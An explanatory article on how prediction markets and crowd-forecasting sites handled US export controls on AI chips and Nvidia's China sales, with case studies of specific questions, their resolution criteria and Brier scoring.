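# Prediction markets on US chip export controls and Nvidia's China sales

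## Background: the chip rules, the forecasting sites and the decisions to be forecast

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and a change in the rules can raise or lower its sales by billions of dollars. Washington has tightened and loosened the rules often. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. On other forecasting sites, they state probabilities without trading. Both kinds of site have covered some of Washington's decisions, so there is a record of what people expected and when. To interpret that record, readers need to know roughly how each site turns opinions into a number. They also need to know a little export law, because a headline like "US lifts chip ban" can cover several legally different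 events.

### Why the United States restricts the chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of data-centre chips working together, and running the finished model for its users takes more. President Joe Biden's Commerce Department issued broad controls on such chips in October 2022. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) summarises the intent as keeping cutting-edge processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. In practice the aim was wider. *Back to the Future*, a note by the consultancy Rhodium Group on the policy turn of July 2025, describes the Biden approach as "freeze-in-place", in which Washington set a ceiling on the chips China could buy and tightened it over time so that the American lead in AI would grow.

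President Donald Trump's administration inherited that ceiling in January 2025 but later argued for selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the export limits. The administration argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, while Chinese developers who built on American chips would keep needing them. Rhodium Group calls this approach a "sliding scale" because it implies that Washington will permit better Nvidia chips as Huawei's improve.

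Bargaining also affects the chip rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the H20 reversal was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's own chip and AI industry, from "transactional" ones that are meant to be traded away. Officials put the H20 ban in the transactional group only in July 2025, when they were already reversing it.

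Forecasters can't tell from the legal text whether a control is transactional, and will last only until somebody offers enough in exchange, or foundational, and should outlast any single negotiation. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, still could not tell whether Washington meant to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions of its development. Forecasters who try to deduce the next decision from the policy's purpose therefore have to assume what that purpose is.

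### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. An export control forbids sending a product abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. For AI chips BIS defines the product mostly by performance thresholds. Nvidia, in its quarterly filing of August 2026, lists the main measures:

- total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on;
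- performance density, which relates that figure to the area of the chip;
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips;
- memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes its own memory.

The first measure, total processing performance, is roughly 15,800 for Nvidia's H200, which performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The figure is about 2,400 for the H20 and about 36,000 for the newer B200. BIS uses several measures because a designer can usually stay within the limit on any single one. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to meet the limits in force at the time, and BIS later placed both under export controls.

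The controls depend on the buyer as well as the chip. The China controls also apply to Hong Kong and Macau, and to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The seller of a chip above the threshold must get a licence from BIS before the sale. Whether this amounts to a ban depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise, which few can. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application without presuming an answer, but can still refuse.

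The H200 is a stronger chip that Nvidia did not design for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved applications to sell it there to case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The law firm Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) points out that the chips still require a licence and that BIS changed only how it treats the applications. This distinction matters to forecasters because "Will the US drop the licence requirement for the H200?" and "Will the US open the way to H200 sales?" sound alike, but under this rule the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes.

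The rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the B200. Tang and Tran report that sellers must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American users. Total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that this makes them imports, and so exposes them to a 25% duty that Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026.

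### Published rules, letters and assurances

BIS can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule or by sending a letter. It issues the text of a rule, files it for public inspection and prints it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where anyone can read which chips and buyers the rule covers. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that variant in November 2026 for a rule on remote access, the renting of computing power over the internet. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated Sunday 15 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 16 November as the filing date and 19 November as the publication and effective date, followed by 60 days for comments.

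BIS can act faster with an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company and is not published. It used such letters for the first limits on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, some weeks before the October rule, and for the H20 ban. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed to the US securities regulator. The public found out on 15 April, so for six days people who forecast an H20 ban from public information were forecasting something that had already happened. Rhodium Group noted that more than three months later BIS had still not followed the letter with a rule, so a question about a *published* H20 rule would have stood at No while Nvidia was writing off billions of dollars of inventory.

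The US can loosen controls with even less formal documentation. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it that BIS would grant H20 licences. The licence requirement stayed in place, and the first licences came in August. Beijing then restricted H20 purchases, and Nvidia reported that it could not sell its inventory of the chip. Beijing also restricted H200 imports. By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Forecasting a decision in Washington is therefore of little help in forecasting Nvidia's sales.

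### The decisions from October 2022 to November 2026

Nvidia's filings give only the month for several of the decisions. Where a decision took more than one step, the table gives the day the government or the company announced it. The exception is the H20 letter, for which the table gives the day Nvidia heard of it.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Source for the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tightening | Rhodium Group |
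| July 2023 | The government extends the licence requirement for some A100 and H100 products to further customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East | Tightening | Nvidia |
| October 2023 | BIS revises its thresholds and catches the A800, among others | Tightening | Nvidia |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule, which sorts countries into three tiers for access to AI chips | Tightening | Nvidia |
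| 9 April 2025 | An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on the H20 | Tightening | Nvidia |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule and will replace it | Loosening | Morrison Foerster |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces White House assurances of H20 licences | Loosening | Rhodium Group |
| August 2025 | The government begins to grant H20 licences | Loosening | Nvidia |
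| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that the United States will allow H200 sales to China | Loosening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Loosening | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| February 2026 | The government begins to grant H200 licences for small amounts | Loosening | Nvidia |
| 15 November 2026 | BIS releases its rule on remote access | Tightening | Bureau of Industry and Security |

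Counting these entries doesn't give a reliable base rate, because several are stages of one decision. The July and August 2025 entries both belong to the H20 reversal, and the three from December 2025 to February 2026 are an announcement, the rule that carried it out and the licences under that rule. Once Trump had made the announcement, the later steps were far easier to forecast than a fresh change of course. Counted separately, the entries show five tightenings in a row, then six loosenings, then a tightening, which overstates how often a new decision goes the same way as the last.

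Officials also spoke of the government taking a 15% share of H20 sales. According to an analysis on JD Supra, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. Both arrangements still count as loosenings because Nvidia could legally sell more than before.

The November 2026 rule is harder to label, though most of it tightens controls. Chinese companies can rent time on chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them, and BIS set out to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H200s' worth. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception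 for many American-owned buyers. But the rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, a year and a half after BIS had announced that it would not enforce it. Both May 2025 and November 2026 are therefore defensible answers to a question about when the diffusion rule ended.

According to BIS's announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so people who had been watching BIS for signs of it may have been watching the wrong agency.

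Dates cause a similar but smaller problem. The plan for the January 2026 change became public on 8 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A question with a deadline of 14 January could have resolved yes or no, depending on whether it required an announcement, an issued rule or a published one.

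### Where the probabilities come from

Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it resolves as Yes or No. The sites differ in who applies those rules and in how they derive a probability from their users' input.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets where a contract typically pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 30 cents, a buyer risks 30 cents to gain 70 and breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance, so people read the price as a 30% probability. Someone who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, and enough such buyers push the price up. This reading is only approximate because fees and thin trading can keep the price away from any trader's estimate.

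Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, and settles its own contracts under rules it sets in advance. Polymarket's main exchange is built on cryptocurrency and uses an outside system, UMA, to settle contracts. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within a set time. If someone objects and the dispute persists, holders of UMA's digital token, who may themselves have bet on the question, vote on the outcome.

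Manifold works like a market but uses play money. A program is always available to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase, so the page shows a probability even when only a few people have taken part. Because any user can write a question, one often appears within hours of a rumour. The person who wrote the question normally settles it too, so the wording and the verdict both depend on how careful one volunteer is.

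Crowd forecasting sites collect predictions without trading. Metaculus users enter a probability, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open, run by a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, also publishes a median of recent forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, belongs to the research organisation RAND and puts questions of interest to US policymakers to a crowd in much the same way. On all three sites, staff judge the outcomes.

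A trader with strong information and a large stake can move a market price alone, while on a crowd site the same person counts as roughly one forecaster among many. This limits the influence of a wealthy trader who is wrong, but also that of a single person who is well informed. Crowd forecasts can also become outdated. After a surprise like the H20 letter, the data still include a 10% forecast that someone entered a month ago and hasn't updated. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

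Nvidia's share price also reflects investors' forecasts of US policy, because it depends partly on the sales they expect in China, which depend on what they expect Washington to allow. The shares fell more than 6% on news of the H20 requirement, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025), and rose more than 4% on the reversal that July, according to Becher.

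### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 20%:

- the event happens: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64
- the event does not happen: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Scores from different sites may not be directly comparable. Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for the Yes and No answers, which doubles the score, so the 0.64 above would be 1.28 there.

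One outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. Events with a true chance of 20% do happen, one time in five, and when one does, the forecaster who said 20% gets a bad score for a perfect forecast. The arithmetic makes this plain. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score over many repetitions is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% averages 0.16 and one who says 60% averages 0.32, which is twice as bad. But one time in five the event happens, and then the worse forecaster scores 0.16 and the better one 0.64, so a single question can rank them in the wrong order.

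Having more questions makes it easier to judge a forecaster's accuracy, but only slowly. If a site gives a 20% chance to each of 20 unrelated events and is right, about four should happen, give or take two. If the true chance is 40%, about eight should happen, again give or take two. So 20 questions are barely enough to tell a good forecaster from one who is off by a factor of two. Washington took about a dozen steps on Nvidia's chips in four years, several of them stages of the same decision, and the forecasting sites did not have questions on all of them.

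## Defining the event: the October 2023 rule and the A800 question

Good Judgment Open had a question on one of those steps, the October 2023 rule that covered Nvidia's A800. The crowd's final forecast was 10% Yes, and the question closed No on 10 November 2023. For the previous 18 days, Nvidia had needed a licence to ship the chip to China. The crowd was still right, because export controls take effect in stages and the question was about a later stage, which was still a week away.

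### The stages of a control

A headline about a chip ban may refer to any of these:

- a press report that officials are considering a measure;
- an announcement, in which officials say they have decided on it or release the text;
- an is-informed letter or similar notice to one company;
- publication of a rule in the Federal Register;
- the rule's effective date, from which unlicensed exports break the law;
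- the grant of a licence;
- delivery of the chips;
- revenue, when the sale or the lack of one shows up in Nvidia's quarterly accounts.

The order varies, and a control can stall partway, as the H20 ban did for months at the letter stage. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that BIS is using such letters more and more. A question that counts only published rules therefore probably misses more of BIS's actions than it would have a few years ago.

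The later stages matter more when the US government loosens a control. Tang and Tran describe the H200 licensing change of January 2026 as reopening a pathway for sales, but Nvidia later halted shipments. Permission and delivery are separate events, and traders in 2026 could bet on each.

Revenue is the easiest stage to get wrong because it also depends on customers whom the rule doesn't affect. When BIS announced the October 2023 rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was strong. Five weeks later the company forecast a steep fall in its China sales for the current quarter, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia outlook beats expectations but worries over regulations linger* (2023). Although the chips under the new controls had brought in nearly a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales, its forecast for total revenue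 was above Wall Street's targets. By late November, an October prediction that the rule would cut Nvidia's China sales looked right, but the same prediction about its total sales looked wrong.

### The A800 in October 2023

In late June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington was considering new limits on exports of AI chips. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) started from that report. Forecasters had to predict whether new restrictions would prohibit exporting the A800 to China, or to listed Chinese companies, without a licence. A restriction would count as imposed only "upon the effective date of a rule published by the US government".

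The staff otherwise wrote the question carefully. They tied "A800" to a published list of specifications, so that Nvidia could not make the outcome unclear by selling a different chip under the same name. They also specified that a ban would count whether it covered all Chinese firms or only those on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies.

Nvidia had designed the A800 to sit just below the limit on networking speed in the 2022 controls. On 17 October 2023, BIS announced a new rule. According to CSET (2023), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the rule replaced networking speed with performance density as a criterion, and so covered the A800. Nvidia's filing on the day of the announcement listed the A800 among the chips that now needed a licence. BIS would review applications for China under a presumption of denial, so the requirement was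 close to a ban.

Nvidia could still legally sell two key AI chips to Chinese customers on 18 October 2023, although some of the press treated the new rule as an immediate ban. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023), published that day, reported that the company could no longer sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule for public inspection on 18 October and published it on 25 October, according to a BIS notice that the compliance firm Visual Compliance reproduces. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the general effective date as 17 November, 30 days after the filing. Nvidia had told investors that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication, which would have been 24 November. The discrepancy made no difference to a question that closed on 10 November, but it would have mattered a great deal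 to one that closed on 20 November, when the rule was in effect by BIS's date but not by Nvidia's.

The delay was deliberate. A commenter on the 2022 controls had asked for more time between a rule's release and its effective date, and BIS agreed that this would reduce confusion and help companies comply. But it warned that buyers in China could use a long delay to stockpile. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article summarised by Fortune (2023), that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for the year and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November.

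On Monday 23 October the US government closed that window by telling Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to products with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centres. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among them. The government usually gives companies a few weeks to ship existing orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Nvidia disclosed the notice on 24 October, the day before the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

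So for this one chip and this one deadline, the answer depended on the stage:

| Stage | Date for the A800 | Had it happened before 10 November? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press report | Late June 2023 | Yes |
| Announcement | 17 October | Yes |
| Notice to Nvidia | 23 October | Yes |
| Publication | 25 October | Yes |
| General effective date | 17 November | No |
| Effect on Nvidia's reported China revenue | Results for the quarter that began on 30 October | No |

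The answer also depended on the chip. Nvidia's filing of 17 October listed the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, among the products that the rule covered, but the early notice applied only to data-centre products. If Good Judgment Open had asked the same question about the RTX 4090, the answer would have been No on any reading, because Nvidia could still ship the card until 17 November.

### Whether No was the right answer

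No is the better answer if the criteria are read literally. The rule's general effective date was public and fell a week after the deadline. The staff presumably chose the effective date of a published rule because it is easy to verify, unlike a private notice to one company.

There is a case for Yes even on a literal reading of the criteria, though. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote in the filing that the government had told the company that the interim final rule "is effective immediately". BIS published that rule before 10 November. Since Nvidia was the company that sold the A800, one could argue that the published rule took effect for the A800 on 23 October. But the rule would then have taken effect two days before it was published. A more natural reading is that the government imposed the same requirement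 on Nvidia early by separate means. Still, the criteria did not specify the *general* effective date, so a stricter or more literal-minded judge might have had some trouble deciding.

In substance the answer was Yes. The title was about whether the US would stop unlicensed exports of the A800 to China before 10 November, and the US did. A 10% forecast would have badly misled a Chinese cloud company that was awaiting a delivery in early November and had read only the title. An investor would have had little use for the effective date anyway, because Nvidia's shares, according to Fortune, had been trending down since the announcement.

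The Brier score of the final forecast is very different under the two readings:

- by the criteria, the event did not happen: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- by the substance, it did: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

The score of 0.81 does not show that the crowd failed to foresee the ban, because forecasters were estimating the probability that restrictions would be in force by the deadline, not the probability that a ban was coming. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that BIS would announce restrictions on the A800 before the deadline but, knowing that BIS often delays the effective date, gave an announced rule only a one in eight chance of being in force in time. The right forecast for that person was 0.80 × 0.125, or 10%. If Good Judgment Open had asked about the announcement instead, the same beliefs would have led to a forecast of 80% and a score of 0.04. Forecasters could therefore have ended at 10% whether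 they were nearly certain that a ban was coming or had no idea.

The 0.01 doesn't deserve much credit either. From 18 October anyone following the story could learn that the rule would take effect on 17 November, so for the last three weeks forecasters mostly needed to read the criteria. The crowd was still at 10%, which is a little surprising. Some people may have entered a forecast in the summer and forgotten about it, and others may have read Nvidia's disclosure of 24 October and thought the staff might accept it as a Yes.

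The crowd was right on the A800 question, but the result is almost no evidence that it foresaw the chip controls. The most useful forecast would be from early October, before the announcement. With a 30-day delay, BIS had to file the rule by 10 October for it to take effect before the deadline, and it missed that date by eight days. The crowd may have expected the rule to be late or not expected it at all, and the published results don't show which because they contain only the final forecast. Interest was also low, with 51 people making 212 forecasts, while the site's older questions averaged 200 people and 571 forecasts.

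### RAND's question on new controls in 2025

While the A800 question covered a narrow period, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered a narrow geographic area. It would resolve Yes if such controls on any of advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and the question resolved No.

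The question counted only measures that applied broadly, not those aimed at a single country or company, although its title seems to cover any tightening of US chip controls. If BIS had published a rule in September 2025 banning sales of all Nvidia chips to China alone, the question would still have resolved No. The H20 letter of April 2025 came before the window, but it would have failed anyway because it was addressed to one company. The October 2023 rule would probably have been broad enough because, by CSET's count, it placed restrictions on more than 40 countries besides China and Macau.

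This was a reasonable choice for RAND's purposes. The staff wrote the question after the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system, and evidently wanted to know whether Washington would create another. The 5% forecast has almost no bearing on Nvidia's China sales. BIS often writes a China control so that it covers every country under a US arms embargo. Such a rule mostly affects China in practice, and the criteria leave it to the staff to decide whether its formal coverage is broad enough to count.

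Some of the crowd's earlier forecasts on this question can be recovered from old user pages, unlike those on the A800 question. RAND's site showed each user how far the crowd had moved since that user's last forecast. One of these pages, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, shows the crowd at 10% in December 2025, down 45 points since 9 May, which implies about 55% then. Two other users' pages imply about 56% on 31 July and about 41% on 26 August.

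| Date in 2025 | Crowd forecast of Yes | Brier score, given the No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 May | about 55% | 0.30 |
| 31 July | about 56% | 0.31 |
| 26 August | about 41% | 0.17 |
| December | 9–10% | about 0.01 |
| Final | 5% | 0.0025 |

Until at least the end of July, the crowd was doing slightly worse than somebody who answers 50% to everything. Its forecasts had some basis, because the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it would replace the diffusion rule, and a worldwide replacement with new restrictions would have counted. No replacement came, and the probability fell as the year ran out. The final score of 0.0025 mostly reflects how little time was left. The May and July figures, or an average over the life of the question, better show how well the crowd foresaw policy.

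BIS eventually restricted cloud access, one of the three items on RAND's list. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, almost eleven months after the window closed.

### The 2026 successor on frontier AI

On 4 November 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a related question, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). It covered controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development", meaning development of the most advanced models. The controls had to take effect by 31 July 2026. The criteria are much longer than those of the other 2025 question and settle several points it left unclear. For instance, a rule with an effective date inside the window counts even if the government delays enforcement. An executive order also counts if it directly imposes restrictions instead of merely calling for a study.

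The criteria became narrower in other ways. An ordinary chip control no longer counted. The text of the regulation had to identify AI models, their weights or their training as what it controlled, and had to target models near the frontier. RAND still excluded measures limited to one country or one company. The crowd's estimate was 14% in December 2025 and 16% the following March, when 50 people had made 92 forecasts.

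The exclusion came to matter on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a Californian AI company, by letter that it could no longer provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive in another letter on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

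The US directive did not count under RAND's criteria because it applied to one company, although few people in mid-June would have denied that it was an export control on frontier AI. It may also have failed because it restricted who could use two finished models, while the question was about exports of weights and about the computing power for developing new models. As in 2023, a notice to a single company did in a day what the question writers had expected a general rule to do.

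RAND does not appear to have published an outcome for this question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, and its archive preserves 298 scored questions out of the 409 it published. Staff resolved a question on June's global temperature on 27 July 2026, so they were still working four days before the window for new controls ended. If nobody resolved the frontier question, the most likely answer is No, because the Anthropic directive did not qualify and the remote-access rule was still more than three months away. Entering 16% and No in a table of RAND's results would present that inference as RAND's own resolution.

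### Wider wording, higher probability

Within days of the Anthropic directive, a user of the play-money site Manifold wrote a question that avoids most of these problems. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) is about whether the government will restrict any other American model before the end of 2026. It resolves Yes as soon as the government issues a binding order, even if the government later withdraws it. A directive to a single company counts, as does a restriction that applies only to China. The user also listed the existing sanctions and controls that do not count, so that routine enforcement can't trigger a Yes, and promised not to trade.

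In June the market stood at 52%, with 23 traders, compared with RAND's 16% in March. The difference is partly due to news, because the government had just shown that it was willing to issue such an order. It must also be partly due to wording, since many more government actions would produce a Yes. One trader, apparently an automated account, bought Yes at 50%, arguing that the other traders were underestimating how broad the criteria were. The market provides no direct evidence about Nvidia, because its author excluded controls on chips.

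A question can also be too broad. Manifold's *Will US BIS announce a new export control update affecting AI accelerators* had a deadline of 30 September 2026 and counted nearly any formal BIS action that affected AI chips, even an advisory opinion. It would have resolved Yes whether a new rule banned H200 exports or allowed them, so an Nvidia shareholder could not have learned from even a perfect forecast whether controls would tighten or loosen. The page showed 75%, but this was just a starting value because nobody had traded.

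### A checklist for resolution criteria

The list works for writing a question and for deciding whether somebody else's forecast is any use.

- Name one stage, in the title as well as the small print. The title of the A800 question was about whether the US would "impose" restrictions, and by the deadline it had announced them, published them and applied them to Nvidia.
- Decide whether a letter or notice to a single company counts. This decided the substance of the A800 case in 2023 and kept the Anthropic directive out of RAND's question in 2026.
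- If the effective date is what matters, specify either the general date in the Federal Register or the first date on which the control binds any seller. For the A800 these were 25 days apart.
- Count back from the deadline. If BIS allows its usual 30 days, a question that closes on 10 November is really about whether BIS will file a rule by 10 October.
- Identify the product by name and specification. Good Judgment Open did this well. The early notice covered the A800 and left out the RTX 4090, although both were under the same rule.
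- Say which countries and buyers the measure must reach. A reader who skipped this part of RAND's 2025 criteria could have taken 5% for the chance of new controls on China.
- State the direction. "A new export control update" can be a ban or the end of one.
- Say what happens if the government changes its mind. The Anthropic directive lasted 18 days, and only the Manifold author spelled out that an order counts even if the government later withdraws it.
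- Save the forecast at regular intervals, with the date. The final figure for the A800 question comes from three weeks after the announcement, and RAND closed its site before publishing an outcome for the 2026 question.
- When quoting a forecast, quote the event with it. "A 10% chance that a published rule would take effect before 10 November" is accurate. "A 10% chance of an A800 ban" is not, and nobody on Good Judgment Open had forecast that.

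## Checking whether forecasters saw the reversals coming: the diffusion rule and the H20 ban

In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the AI diffusion rule. In July it promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, three months after it had stopped the sales. Forecasts of these reversals could show whether forecasters can anticipate changes in US policy, but the final probabilities, as with the A800 question, mostly measure whether forecasters read the news.

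### A test for foresight

A fairer test has four steps:

1. Find the moment when the public could first learn of the decision. This is often a press report that comes days before the official announcement.
2. Take the last probability from before that moment.
3. Compare its Brier score with that of a simple baseline, and pick the baseline before looking at the outcome.
4. Work out how much of the movement towards the right answer came before that moment and how much came after it.

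Suppose a market on whether BIS will lift a control opens at 30%. It drifts up to 45% by the day before the first report, jumps to 90% the next day and closes at 99%, and BIS does lift the control. The closing price gets a near-perfect score of 0.0001. The price from the day before the report scores 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Only 15 points of the 69-point rise came before the report.

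The cut-off is the first press report that officials have decided on a change. Forecasters may use earlier reports that officials are considering one, and judging how much weight to give those reports is a large part of forecasting skill.

Forecasters can be compared with a baseline of 50%, or with a "nothing will change" baseline that gives every proposed change a 10% chance. The second baseline gets a Brier score of 0.01 when a change doesn't happen, which is most of the time, and 0.81 when it does. If a study covers only the reversals, this baseline will look terrible and a commentator who predicted a reversal every week will look brilliant. A fair comparison also has to include questions about changes that never happened.

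Checking forecasts of a secret decision requires two cut-off dates. If officials tell a company a week before the public hears, the price from the day before the private notice measures foresight, while the price from the day before the public disclosure also reflects any leaks. A rise between those dates that public news doesn't explain suggests that somebody who knew was trading.

### What the diffusion rule did

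The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the aim was to keep the means of building advanced AI away from adversaries and most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule divided the world as follows:

- Tier 1 was a group of close allies, which could buy American AI chips with few restrictions.
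- Tier 2 was most other countries. They faced caps on the number of chips, with more room for buyers that accepted strict reporting or countries that reached an understanding with Washington.
- Tier 3 was the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, which could not buy advanced chips at all.

The diffusion rule divided the European Union's single market, placing some member states in the first tier and others in the second, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as balancing control of the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for Washington in deals with individual countries.

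The diffusion rule changed little for Nvidia's direct sales to China, because earlier controls already covered them. It mattered for China because of third countries, where Chinese companies might otherwise get chips they could not import. Forecasters therefore had little reason to take the end of the rule as a sign that China would soon get better chips, even though the H20 reversal followed two months later.

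The timetable was unusually helpful to forecasters because any decision was likely to come by the middle of May. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The new administration had four months to decide, and if it did nothing, a rule that chipmakers strongly opposed would begin to bind them.

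### The Manifold market on the rule

The user-created Manifold market *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025) covered the administration's first six months. It would resolve Yes if the core of the rule survived through July 2025 with only minor modifications, and No if the administration rolled back major portions, materially weakened the scope or enforcement, or substituted a fundamentally different framework.

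An early copy of the page shows a price of 66%, with six traders. By 2 August the price was 3%, with 14 traders, and the author settled the market as No that day.

| Forecast that the rule would stay | Brier score, given the No |
| --- | --- |
| 90% ("nothing will change") | 0.81 |
| 66% (early price) | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 3% (by 2 August) | 0.0009 |

The test requires the last price before 7 May, when the press reported that the rule would be scrapped, and neither price is that one. No public copy of the page appears to give a dated price from that week. The 66% is undated, but it must be older than the 3%, because fewer people had traded on the market at that point and that number can only grow. If it comes from before 7 May, the traders' forecast was then worse than a coin toss. If it comes from afterwards, none of the six traders had yet acted on the news. In either case, traders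 could still have expected the reversal on 6 May. If the price had fallen to 30% by then, for example, it would score 0.09, and most of the fall would have reflected foresight.

The list of top traders shows that the most successful one made a profit of 516 units of play money. Earning that much by betting on No when the Yes price was already 3% would have taken a stake of about 16,700 units, and the whole market traded only 5,602. So this trader bet against the rule while its survival still looked reasonably likely, but that could have been in February or on the afternoon of 7 May. Manifold records the time of every trade, so the market's trading history could probably show which.

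### What was public before 7 May

Even as an early forecast, 66% looks too high. Under the market's wording, the administration could produce a No in several ways, but a Yes only by leaving an inherited rule mostly alone. According to the market's description, industry strongly opposed the rule, and its last-minute origin made it a likely target for review.

Expert opinion was more divided than that suggests. Rhodium Group thought the rule's goals overlapped neatly with Trump's priorities, although it found the design highly interventionist and expected revisions. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned that an administration that scrapped the whole framework would soon need another way to close the gaps in its China controls. A reader of either could reasonably have expected amendment instead of repeal. But a substantial amendment would also have made the answer No, so these analyses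 gave little reason to buy Yes at 66%.

A better argument for Yes was that agencies are slow. Amending a regulation takes drafting, review inside the government and publication, and six months is a short time for all three. That reasoning was right about the regulation, which was still on the books when the market closed, but the administration had stopped enforcing it.

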